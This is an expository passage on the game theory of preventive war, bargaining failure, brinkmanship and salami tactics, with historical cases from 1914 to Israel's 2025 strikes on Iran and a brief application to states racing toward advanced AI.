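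Moving first has less of an advantage over waiting when imitation is cheap. In Reinganum's 1982 model, the losers can copy a discovery immediately and for free, and the more they earn by copying, the less effort every firm puts into research. Firms still do research even when a copier earns as much as the inventor, because a firm that waited might find that its rival never succeeded. If success were certain, every firm would prefer to let another do the work.

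In practice, imitation takes time. When the chip maker Transmeta unveiled a low-power processor in 2000, Intel pledged to match it in the first half of 2001, which still left Transmeta alone in the market for some months. A pioneer gains less from hurrying when rivals can match it sooner.

A follower can also learn from a pioneer's mistakes. Suppose that one of two designs will work, nobody knows which, and building either costs 40. The first firm to build a working design wins 100. A pioneer that picks at random has an expected profit of 10. A follower that watches the pioneer builds the other design only if the first one fails, so its expected profit is 30. The follower does better even though the winner takes everything. It would lose this advantage if the pioneer could switch to the other design before the follower was ready to build.

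## Why would the side that is losing ground strike early?

In the contests described so far, a side that fell behind could work harder, wait or give up. A state can also attack while it still has a good chance of winning. But war is so wasteful that it isn't obvious why a rational state would ever choose it.

### Why war is a puzzle

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states would both gain if they could agree beforehand on the division that a war would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that any explanation of war between rational states has to show what stops them from reaching such an agreement. In his example, two players have $100 to divide. Either can start a war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each player on average, and both would prefer any split that gives each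 more than $30.

Greater strength changes which splits both players would accept, but such splits still exist. If one player had a 70 per cent chance of winning, war would be worth $50 to that player and $10 to the other. Both would then prefer any split that gave the stronger player between $50 and $90 to war. This is the bargaining model of war, and in its simplest form the players don't fight.

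Fearon finds two main reasons why real states might go to war. One is private information. Each government knows things about its own forces that its rival doesn't, and has an incentive to hide them or to bluff. If both players in the example were certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy them both. The other is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it once it is stronger, since no court or police force will make a state honour its promises.

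Fearon also allowed that some prizes, such as a throne, might be impossible to divide. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replies that two states could draw lots for such a prize, with the same odds a war would give them, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser of the draw could refuse to hand over the prize, so this too is a commitment problem. Powell also doubts that private information can explain long wars, because after a few years of fighting each side has a good idea of what the other can do.

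### Preemptive and preventive attacks

A state attacks preemptively when it believes its rival is about to attack and wants the advantage of striking first. It attacks preventively when it expects to be weaker later, even if it doesn't think an attack is imminent.

Fearon compares the preemptive case to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to. In the $100 example, suppose that whoever attacks first has a 65 per cent chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth $45, so each player must get at least that much to keep the peace, and the range of acceptable shares shrinks from $30–$70 to $45–$55. If the chance is 75 per cent, each player needs at least $55, so no division of the $100 can satisfy both.

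Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself. European leaders held extreme views about this advantage in 1914, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle, because fewer bargains are safe from a surprise attack. Powell treats it as a very rapid form of decline, because a state that waits becomes weaker by giving its rival the chance to strike first.

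Fearon considers preventive motives more common and more important. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

### How fast can a state decline before it fights?

Suppose two states divide a pie worth 1 in every period. If they fight, the winner gets every pie from then on. The declining state would win a war today with probability p1, but from next period its chance falls to p2 and stays there. Fighting reduces its payoff by k, and its discount factor is d. Getting the whole pie every period is worth 1/(1 − d), so fighting today is worth p1/(1 − d) − k to the declining state.

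The rising state can offer at most the whole of today's pie to prevent this. From next period it will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is p2/(1 − d) − k. It may promise more today, but it will have no reason to keep the promise. The declining state therefore fights if

p1/(1 − d) − k > 1 + d·[p2/(1 − d) − k].

This is Fearon's condition, slightly rearranged. With d = 0.9, k = 1 and p1 = 0.70, all the pies together are worth 10, and fighting today is worth 6 to the declining state. The table shows how much of today's pie that state needs to stay at peace.

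| Its chance of winning from next period | Value of fighting next period | Share of today's pie that keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (no decline) | 6.0 | 60% |
| 0.68 | 5.8 | 78% |
| 0.656 | 5.56 | 100% |
| 0.60 | 5.0 | 150% |

The rising state can buy off the declining state if the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 0.68. If that chance falls below about 0.656, the rising state would have to hand over more than everything in dispute, so the declining state attacks.

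Both states would like to avoid this. Suppose the fall is to 0.60 and war reduces the rising state's payoff by 1. A war today would leave the rising state with 2 and the declining state with 6. If the rising state instead gave up 62 per cent of every pie for ever, it would keep 3.8 and its rival would get 6.2. But by next period a war would be worth only 5 to the declining state, so the rising state could cut its offer to 50 per cent and its rival would have to accept. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both sides know that a guarantee of the larger share would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

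The declining state in this example "fears the peace it will have to accept", in Fearon's words, rather than an attack by its rival. The two sides fight even though both understand the situation perfectly, including each other's strength and intentions.

### Why speed matters more than direction

The same fall from 0.70 to 0.60 causes no war if it is spread evenly over five periods. The rising state then never needs to give up more than 78 per cent of a pie to keep the peace. Even a fall from 0.70 to 0.10 can pass peacefully if it takes fifteen periods. The direction of the shift determines which side has a reason to attack, but whether that side attacks depends on how fast the shift happens.

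The attacker need not be the stronger side. With the same d and k, a state that has only a 30 per cent chance of winning will fight if it expects that chance to drop below about 21 per cent.

The rising state, which wants to delay a showdown, becomes the target. It can protect itself by slowing its rise, which doesn't lower its payoff in this example. As long as its rival sees the shift coming, the rising state gets 4 at any pace that keeps the peace, because a faster rise means larger payments today. If it rises so fast that its rival attacks, it gets 2.

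A technology that transfers power all at once is therefore more dangerous than steady economic growth. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this argument to a state that is close to developing artificial superintelligence.

A concession can also shift the balance of strength. If a state gives up high ground such as the Golan Heights, it will be in a weaker position when its rival makes the next demand. Powell describes a 1996 result by Fearon in which the state never fights, provided that each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly. The rival keeps each demand just small enough that fighting isn't worthwhile. War becomes possible when a single concession, perhaps of a mountain pass, changes the odds sharply.

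These results differ from power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958. In that theory, war is most likely when a rising state that dislikes the existing order draws close to the dominant state in power, and the rising state usually starts it. Parity has no special importance in the bargaining model. In the example, the largest fall a state will tolerate in one period grows smoothly as the state gets weaker, from 4.4 percentage points at a strength of 0.70 to 6.7 points at 0.50. A rising state also has good reason not to attack, because it can demand more later. Explaining why it might attack anyway requires an extra assumption in the bargaining model, such as a dominant state that underestimates it and offers too little.

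### Who keeps what peace saves

Fearon's condition assumes that the rising state will make all the offers and so keep everything that the two sides save by not fighting. Powell's condition is more general. He asks for the most that the rising state could credibly promise, which would leave it with only what it could get by fighting. Let R1 and R2 be the value of war to the rising state now and next period, D1 the value of war to the declining state now, and T the total value of the pies. Bargaining is certain to fail if

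d·R2 − R1 > T − (R1 + D1).

The left side measures how far power shifts in one period, and the right side is what both states together save by keeping the peace. In the example, R1 is 2, D1 is 6 and T is 10, so the states together save 2. War is then certain only if the declining state's chance of winning will fall below about 0.456. If it will fall to between 0.456 and 0.656, the outcome depends on how the two states would later share the savings.

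That division also determines how much a higher cost of war deters an early attack. If the cost doubles to 2 for each side, Powell's threshold drops from 0.456 to 0.244, but Fearon's drops only from 0.656 to 0.644. A costlier war makes attacking now less attractive, but it also weakens the declining state's threat to fight later. If its rival will take full advantage of that weakness, the declining state has almost as much reason to attack now as it had when war was less costly.

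Powell also gives a rule for very patient states. If war destroys a fraction D of everything at stake, a one-step shift in the odds can cause war when it exceeds D/(1 − D). For a war that destroys a fifth, the threshold is 25 percentage points. Economic growth rarely gives a state that much in one step, but a new weapon might.

### What changes when a state chooses to arm

So far, this section has taken the shift in power as given. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts result from military investment, which a government can decide not to make. If its rival can observe the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the government from investing, and peace prevails. In the example, a visible arms programme that would cut the rival's chance of winning to 0.60 would provoke an attack and leave the rising state with 2. The rising state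 gets 4 without the programme, so it doesn't start one.

A state that arms in secret can keep giving its rival 60 per cent of the pie until the programme succeeds, then cut that share to 50 per cent. Doing so is worth 4.9 to it. Its rival knows this and may therefore attack without conclusive evidence of arming. Neither side's behaviour is fully predictable, because the rival would have no reason to attack if the suspect never armed, and the suspect would have every reason to arm if its rival never attacked. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) notes that models of this kind can have equilibria in which one side arms only some of the time and the other attacks only some of the time.

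In Bas and Coe's model, each state knows that its rival is trying to get a new weapon but not when it will succeed. They find that war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting. Suppose the rival's success would cut the declining state's chance of winning from 0.70 to 0.60. With the earlier values of d and k, the declining state should attack only if the rival's programme has more than a 44 per cent chance of succeeding by the next period. If success would cut its chance of winning to 0.40, the threshold drops to 15 per cent. A government that thinks its rival's success is still far off can wait. Bas and Coe suggest this is partly why President Truman did not attack the Soviet Union before it had the atomic bomb.

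In a later model by Bas and Coe, a state sees only some of its rival's progress toward a weapon and holds off attacking until the rival seems about to succeed. It may learn of the progress too late and be surprised by the weapon, or misread what it sees and start a "mistaken" war.

In their 2012 model, Bas and Coe also revise Fearon's view that a declining state fears peace more than attack. In Fearon's model, power always shifts towards the same side. When either side might get the next weapon, power could shift in either direction, and a later war becomes a real possibility. They find that a higher chance of war in the future makes war more likely today, since peace is worth less if it probably won't last.

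In another group of models, which Bas and Coe say includes work by Jackson and Morelli (2009), both sides can choose how much to arm. Arming costs money, so a state may want to attack even if it isn't declining. Powell compares the cost of a war with the cost of deterring one for ever. Suppose two very patient states together spend 25 per cent of their income on arms every year, and a war would destroy 20 per cent of that income for good but let the winner disarm. At least one of them would do better by attacking, even if striking first gave no military advantage. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war.

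### When an attack only buys time

Fearon and Powell assume that a war settles the matter permanently. In practice, a state may bomb a weapons plant, and its rival may then rebuild it. Bas and Coe point out that a limited attack would presumably do less damage than a full war, but that the attacker might have to repeat it.

The value of a delay depends on the attacker's patience. With a discount factor of 0.9, delaying a permanent loss of income by five periods is worth 41 per cent as much as preventing it. For a more patient attacker, with a factor of 0.95, it is worth only 23 per cent as much. Patient states, which care most about long-term decline, therefore have the least to gain from a temporary solution.

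Fearon notes that the rising state can also have an incentive to give away some of the sources of its new strength, since this may save it from attack. In the classical European balance of power, states that gained territory were under pressure to let their rivals make matching gains, a practice known as compensation. Bas and Coe doubt that compensation would work for a decisive weapon, because the transfers would have to be so large that they threatened the survival of the state making them. An agreement not to develop the weapon would fail if neither side could detect cheating. Smaller transfers might be acceptable for a less important weapon, but in their model such weapons don't cause wars anyway.

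The declining state may not know whether its rival would exploit its new power. A rising state with hostile aims has good reason to act friendly until it is strong enough to stop pretending, so friendliness alone proves little. *Hedging for Better Bets* argues that a declining state can learn more through limited containment, which means restraining its rival by means short of war. A hostile state then gains less by pretending, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In this model, that evidence can be enough to prevent war even when the shift in power is large.

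*Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that the danger is smaller than earlier models predicted. In its model, states are uncertain about the balance of power and continually try to update their estimates. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer of them, and a sudden window of opportunity threatens peace less. Statistical tests on power shifts and wars between states supported the model.

Fearon doesn't think fear of decline usually causes war on its own, and he cites the political scientist Jack Levy for the same view. In July 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing army, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. In Fearon's reading, their fear made them much more willing to risk war, and other problems, such as private information, may have helped turn that risk into war.

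## How can one side gain by drawing a crisis out?

In the models of preventive war, a declining state can attack as soon as it decides to. Real governments usually protest, negotiate and apply limited pressure first, which takes time. A rival that keeps building during that time gains from every month it puts off the showdown.

### Running down the clock

Suppose a state needs 12 months to bring a weapons programme to the point where its opponent can no longer stop it. The opponent plans to take four steps, three months apart: a protest, sanctions, an ultimatum and a strike. If it protests in month 3, it won't strike until month 12, which is too late. To strike in time, the opponent has to start before month 3, leave less time between steps or skip some of them.

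| When the opponent first acts | What it has time for, at three-month intervals |
|---|---|
| Before month 3 | All four steps |
| From month 3, but before month 6 | Two steps and then the strike |
| From month 6, but before month 9 | One step and then the strike |
| From month 9, but before month 12 | Only the strike |

If the strike will come too late, the earlier steps also lose most of their force. A builder that knows the timetable can ignore the ultimatum and worry only about the damage from the sanctions themselves.

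The builder can make the opponent's timetable even tighter. If the builder offers talks and the opponent delays its next step by two months to hold them, the opponent has to start before month 1. The same is true if the builder moves the equipment underground, so that the point of no return comes in month 10. Any proposed ladder of responses to a rival's AI project has the same timing problem.

The builder may gain from delay even if the opponent starts early enough to strike before the builder finishes. Suppose the opponent protests in month 2 and so can strike in month 11. The builder can work until just before the strike and then agree to stop. Unless the agreement makes it dismantle what it has built, it will be about a month from finishing if the crisis resumes.

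### Moves too small to answer

A side can also draw out a crisis by taking what it wants in small pieces, an approach known as salami tactics. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military coercion, compares this to a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades, and before long the parents are calling out not to swim too far. Salami tactics work because no commitment can define every violation exactly, and no government will start a war because a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. A state can stop a convoy, call it a mistake if anyone objects, and do it again on a larger scale if nobody does.

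Suppose a rival may take up to ten slices, and the defender loses 2 points with each one. If the defender responds firmly, it loses 10 points but prevents the current slice and all later ones. Responding to the first slice saves 2 points for certain, and another 18 if the rival would have gone on to take the rest, so it is worthwhile only if the defender thinks there is more than a 44 per cent chance that the rival would have continued. By the fourth slice, that chance has to be more than 67 per cent. From the sixth slice on, a response can't save more than the 10 points lost by responding, even if the defender is certain that the rival would take the rest. The defender may therefore become sure of the pattern only when too little is left to justify a response.

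Schelling's remedy is a reputation for occasionally overreacting. If the rival gains 2 from each slice but would lose 18 from a firm response, it will stop if the chance of a response is above 10 per cent.

The side that gives way can also benefit from doing so gradually. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Sonin, 2008) models a commitment problem in which an aggressor demands concessions by threatening war. A continuous stream of payments keeps the peace better than a single large one. If the aggressor would gain 30 from a war, a payment of 30 today leaves it free to attack tomorrow. At a discount factor of 0.9, a payment of just over 3 in every period is worth slightly more than 30, and the aggressor loses the remaining payments if it attacks.

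### Leaving the other side the last chance to stop

Sometimes a side can take everything it wants before its opponent can respond. This is called a *fait accompli*, French for "accomplished fact". The opponent then has to choose between accepting the new situation and starting a fight to reverse it.

Schelling explains the advantage with a doctrine from accident law, the "last clear chance", which holds a driver responsible for a collision if he could still have prevented it when the other driver no longer could. In strategy, if neither side wants a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves its opponent the last chance to prevent it. The Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek did this when he moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island threatened by the Chinese Communists. The troops could hardly have evacuated under fire, so they would have had to fight if attacked,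 and the United States would probably have had to help them. The Communists therefore had to decide whether there would be a war.

A builder whose programme is already under way is in a similar position, because the programme will continue unless the opponent acts. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, a threat meant to keep someone from starting an action, from compellence, a threat meant to make someone act. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can keep putting off compliance. The deadline must leave the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no need to. An opponent that only had to deter the programme before it began must now set a date for stopping it, and the builder gains each time that date is extended.

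### Brinkmanship and the greatest risk a side will run

When both sides have nuclear weapons, neither can credibly threaten to start an all-out war on purpose, because it would be destroyed too. Schelling argued that a state can instead threaten to let a crisis go on, despite the growing risk that events get out of control. In this strategy, called brinkmanship, each side hopes the other will find the risk intolerable first.

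Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of disaster it would run if it were sure to win by doing so. If it runs a risk of r, it expects (1 − r) × win + r × disaster. It prefers this to conceding as long as r is no greater than

(win − concede) / (win − disaster).

Suppose state A values winning at 20, conceding at −10 and disaster at −280. Its resolve is 30/300, or 10 per cent. State B values winning at 20, conceding at 0 and disaster at −380, so its resolve is 20/400, or 5 per cent. If the risk of disaster were 1 per cent a month, A would hold out for at most about ten months and B for about five. If both sides know these values, B gives way immediately because A would outlast it. A higher monthly risk wouldn't help either side, because both would drop out sooner and run the same total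 risk, according to a result by Barry Nalebuff that Powell cites.

But a deadline can reverse the outcome. Suppose B will win in four months, when it completes a weapons programme. The risk over four months is only 3.9 per cent, so B can hold out until then, even though A has twice its resolve. To make B give way, A has to raise the risk to more than about 1.3 per cent a month, which brings the four-month total above the 5 per cent that B will accept. If A waits until one month is left, it needs a far more dangerous move, one that creates a risk of more than 5 per cent in that month alone, because the danger both sides have already survived no longer affects B's decision. A might still be willing to make that move.

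In practice, neither side knows the other's resolve. Powell argues that this is the only reason such crises happen, since a state that knew it was less resolute would never let one develop. Uncertainty also makes both sides more cautious, because running a greater risk improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state with a resolve of 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. For simplicity, Powell assumes that the payoffs stay the same throughout the crisis, which is hard to justify if one side is building weapons.

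*Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* models a crisis in which a more resolute state pushes harder, but the most resolute state may still lose. A state may even become less likely to win as its resolve increases.

A state can also pressure its rival by using some military force, though this makes escalation more likely. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, finds that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a challenger can manage this trade-off if it has a limited conventional option, one that can succeed without reaching the level of escalation the challenger wants to avoid. An example would be a strike that disabled a weapons plant without starting a wider war.

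Scholars disagree about how well brinkmanship describes real crises. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba. Trachtenberg concluded that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without either side deciding to start one, and that they accepted some risk of this and deliberately used it to influence the Soviets. But according to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, Trachtenberg has also argued that the theory of inadvertent war depends to an extraordinary degree on one interpretation of July 1914.

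According to Gleditsch's review of a book by Reiter, the historical record contains essentially no cases of successful coercion through brinkmanship. If so, A's greater resolve may be worth less than the formula implies, and B has more reason to keep building.

### Threats that a leader can't easily take back

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture given in 1959, lists ways to make a threat believable when carrying it out would hurt the person making it. One is to bind oneself irrevocably, and another is to put up a forfeit, something one will lose by not carrying out the threat. A leader who makes a threat in public puts up a forfeit, because the leader's citizens or colleagues may punish a retreat.

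In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) calls these penalties audience costs. He models a crisis as a war of attrition in which a leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment, and the penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation continues. Leaders can therefore learn from each other's behaviour who would really prefer war to a settlement.

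In the example of A and B, suppose each month of public confrontation lowers the value B places on conceding by 5. After four months, conceding is worth −20 to B, and B's resolve has risen from 5 per cent to 10, the same as A's. Drawing the crisis out has made B harder to force into conceding. But if A's leaders have also made public threats, A's resolve rises too, and both sides become more willing to risk disaster.

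The evidence for this mechanism is weak. Researchers who looked for it in crises since 1945 found hardly any examples. Leaders tend to think it unwise to make a threat that leaves them no way out. Their citizens care more about the policy itself than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier, and they may care about national honour even if the leader never made a threat. Authoritarian rivals don't seem to read democratic threats in the way the theory requires. In the few cases where audience costs played a part, it was secondary, and the public was already hawkish. The mechanism isn't unique to democracies either, since elites in most autocracies can also punish a leader who backs down.

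Soviet behaviour in 1962 shows how a government can avoid committing itself. In September, the Soviet government warned that an attack on Cuba would start a war, but it put the warning in a long, argumentative statement. In October, after President Kennedy publicly demanded that it remove its missiles, it accused the United States of piracy and did not directly address his demand. Schelling thinks the wording was meant to undo an incomplete commitment.

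### When stalling backfires

Drawing a crisis out fails if time hurts the side that is stalling. In 1945, French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, which France intended to annex, and the French warned their allies that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman replied that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended completely on those supplies, and by Schelling's account the message worked. He notes that cutting off supplies does little harm on the first day, so the other side has no single moment when it must respond violently. The French had taken the valley quickly but could not grow stronger while they held it.

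Sanctions can do the same to a weapons programme. In the four-step example, the builder still has six months of work left when sanctions begin in month 6. If they slow the work by a tenth, the programme reaches its point of no return late in month 12 instead of at the start, and the opponent can strike in time. If another country then joins the sanctions each month, and each removes a further tenth of the original pace, the work stops completely with only four and a half of the six months' work done. So a builder that stalls also gives its opponent time to gather allies.

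The opponent may also attack without trying milder steps first. Suppose it would lose 30 by striking and 100 if the programme were completed. If it discovers the programme in month 2, it can try milder steps and strike if they fail, but in month 9 it has time for only one step. An ultimatum would then be better than a strike only if its chance of success were above 70 per cent, which is unlikely when the builder knows that a strike after the ultimatum would come too late. As in Powell's condition for preventive war, the opponent attacks because it would lose too much by waiting.

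Stalling is therefore safest against an opponent that would rather live with the programme than strike, or one that thinks it has more time than it does. The builder can also misjudge how long its opponent will wait. In Schelling's account, the Soviets used salami tactics in Cuba for a long time, apparently unaware that American patience had a limit. He suggests the Korean War may also have begun as an incident its planners hoped was too small to bring an American response.

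## Have states under time pressure struck first, and did waiting cost them?

In the bargaining models, a state attacks when it expects its strength to fall sharply. Leaders have sometimes given this reason for going to war. Their statements are imperfect evidence, because a government that wants war for other reasons can also claim that time is running out. Nobody can observe what would have happened if these leaders had waited.

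### Four attacks by states that thought time was against them

In 1914, German generals expected Russia to finish a major expansion of its army and railways by about 1917. The expansion would let Russia mobilise faster, which would ruin Germany's plan to defeat France within weeks, before Russia was fully mobilised. The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, recalled a conversation that spring with Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, who said that Germany should fight while it could still win, because its enemies would be too strong in two or three years. Jagow wrote this down only after the war had started, but Moltke had also argued for an early war at a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912.

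The war killed about two million German soldiers and ended the German monarchy. The Russian army, which German generals had expected to become a threat by 1917, collapsed that year. But it collapsed under the strain of the war, so we can't tell how strong Russia would have become in peacetime.

The time pressure on Japan in 1941 was easier to measure. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval general staff, told the emperor that the navy had enough oil for about two years, or 18 months if it fought. On those figures, a year of waiting would have left enough for only nine months of war. In September, Nagano compared Japan to a patient who would steadily decline without a dangerous operation. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December and seized the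 oilfields of the Dutch East Indies within months, but it surrendered in August 1945.

The oil embargo was meant to restrain Japan, but it also gave the country a deadline. When President Truman cut off supplies to France in 1945 over its occupation of the Aosta Valley, France withdrew. Unlike France, Japan could try to seize a replacement supply, and it had enough oil in storage to make the attempt. Its leaders also considered the American terms, which included leaving China, unacceptable.

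Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq was much smaller and targeted Osiraq, a research reactor supplied by France. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, quotes Prime Minister Menachem Begin's claim that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein would have built "three, four, five bombs" and the country would have been lost. The Israeli government also wanted to attack before the reactor started operating, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material.

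The raid destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France then refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme further. But Iraq had not been close to building a bomb, and the reactor was under international safeguards that should have made it difficult to use for weapons. Iraq later developed ways of enriching uranium, partly at secret sites. American bombers missed some of its facilities in 1991 because the United States did not know where they were, or even that they existed. Scholars still disagree about how much the 1981 raid achieved.

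In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) judged that an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had no history of direct war. They also expected an attack to achieve little, because Iran had spread its programme over several sites, might have secret ones, and had the expertise to rebuild.

Israel and Iran then exchanged direct strikes in April and October 2024. On 13 June 2025, a day after a sixty-day American deadline for a nuclear deal had passed, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military leadership. The United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could have a weapon within a year, or even a few months. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. But in March the US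 director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran wasn't building a weapon. Netanyahu's estimate concerned how quickly Iran could build one if it chose to.

An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the June strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. In the months after the strikes, international inspectors could not confirm where the enriched uranium was. At a yearly discount factor of 0.9, even a two-year delay is worth 19 per cent as much as stopping a programme permanently.

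### Two decisions to wait

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The following April, the policy paper NSC-68 warned Truman that the Soviets might have 200 bombs by mid-1954, enough to do grave damage in a surprise attack. The United States still had a large lead in 1950, so it had a clear motive to attack before that lead shrank. That August, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a public speech starting a war to compel peace, and the government disowned the speech. On 1 September, the air force suspended a general who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites within a week if ordered to.

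NSC-68 had already rejected the idea. It estimated that an American nuclear attack would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, while the Soviet army could overrun much of Europe in response. It also said that many Americans would find an unprovoked attack morally repugnant. In Powell's terms, peace was worth a great deal to both sides because war would have destroyed so much.

In the early 1960s, the United States faced the same question about China. President Kennedy feared that China's ideology would make it more aggressive once it had the bomb. According to Fuhrmann, American officials considered options including tactical nuclear strikes on China's nuclear facilities and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. They decided against an attack, partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. The Soviet Union, which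 by then had its own quarrel with China, seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969 but also held back. President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

In both cases, the rival acquired the weapons that American officials had predicted but didn't use them as those officials had feared. This may be more than luck. Fuhrmann cites research on over 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 that demanded a change in another state's behaviour, which found that nuclear-armed states were no more successful than other states. If nuclear weapons are of little use for blackmail, a state loses less by letting its rival get them than its leaders tend to assume.

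Waiting did, however, leave the United States vulnerable to a Soviet attack. Both countries' nuclear weapons did not prevent the Cuban missile crisis, in which Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. If he was right, the decision to wait in 1950 could easily have ended in disaster twelve years later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the crisis as evidence that a state may risk nuclear war rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage.

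### What the statistics show

A few famous cases can't show how often time pressure leads to war. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) therefore covers all known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Serious consideration included cases in which a leader approved an attack that never took place, or a state asked another country for help with one. In the 1980s, for example, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant, but India called it off at the last minute.

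They found that a state was more likely to attack or consider attacking if it had previously fought the other country, if the other government was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. The coefficient for previous violent conflict was 2.845 (standard error 1.006), and a positive value means that previous conflict raises the chance of an attack. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is not. Fox and colleagues got the same coefficient in 2020 when they reran the analysis with the original data and code. This rules out a calculation error, but they did not check whether different statistical choices would change the result.

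In an earlier, 2009 version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps also concluded that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation does not deter attackers. But the expected military consequences helped to dissuade the United States from attacking China and North Korea, and Indian officials feared that the world would condemn a raid on Pakistan. With so few attacks to analyse, a statistical test can easily miss an influence that mattered in several cases.

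Most of the attacks also took place during wars already under way, so the nuclear programmes can't have caused those wars. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr in the 1980s as part of its general bombing of economic and industrial targets. By January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime attacks since 1941, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007. Their count leaves out American strikes on Iraqi facilities in 1993 and 1998, which followed disputes over weapons inspections after the Gulf War.

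The peacetime attacks delayed the targets' programmes only modestly. They worked best well before a bomb was close, when the programme still depended on one or two buildings. At that stage, however, the attacker has the least proof that its rival wants a weapon, and the weakest legal case. If a government waits for better evidence, an attack may no longer achieve much.

Sobek, Foster and Robison (2012), in *Conventional Wisdom?*, examined armed conflict of all kinds, not only attacks on nuclear facilities. They found that a state's risk of being attacked, especially over territory, rises as it gets closer to having nuclear weapons. The risk drops sharply once it has them, but not below the risk for states that never sought them. This pattern fits the preventive motive, but it may partly reflect that states in dangerous regions have more reason to seek nuclear weapons.

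Shifts in power come from many sources besides nuclear weapons. Testing the wider theory requires knowing what leaders expected, but most data sets record only how strong states actually were. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) built a statistical model that forecasts each state's future power, and used its forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. They found that when a state's forecast chance of winning a future war rises, other states become more likely to start a war against it. Leaders may not have made the same forecasts, but the forecasts are closer to what the theory requires than a comparison of present strength.

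*Commitment Problems*, a chapter from an online teaching text, offers a rougher test on pairs of states from 1816 to 2010. It measures how much the ratio of their military capabilities changes in the following year. If one state's capabilities stay the same and the other's grow by 10 per cent, the measure is 0.09, slightly above the average of 0.08. Disputes were more likely before larger shifts, but the difference, though statistically significant, was negligible in practice.

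That small effect is weak evidence against the theory. In Fearon's model, a declining state fights only if the shift in power is too large to settle with concessions, and most yearly shifts are small. The test also groups wars with threats and minor clashes, and it uses a one-year horizon, while German generals in 1914 were looking about three years ahead. A better test would focus on large shifts, but these are too rare for precise estimates.

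### Crises that never happened

Preventive attacks are much easier to study than decisions to live with decline, because those decisions often don't lead to a crisis. Suppose 100 states face a rapid loss of power. Ninety accept it or reach a settlement, ten enter a crisis, and five of those ten attack. Anyone who studied only the crises would conclude that half of states facing a rapid loss of power attack, when the true figure is one in twenty.

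Britain, for example, made concessions to the United States rather than fight it. In the 1890s the United States was overtaking Britain in wealth and demanding a say in a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana. Britain agreed to arbitration, and over the following years it left naval dominance of the Caribbean to the Americans. This episode is well known because the United States later became a superpower. Many smaller states must have made similar concessions that nobody has recorded in a data set.

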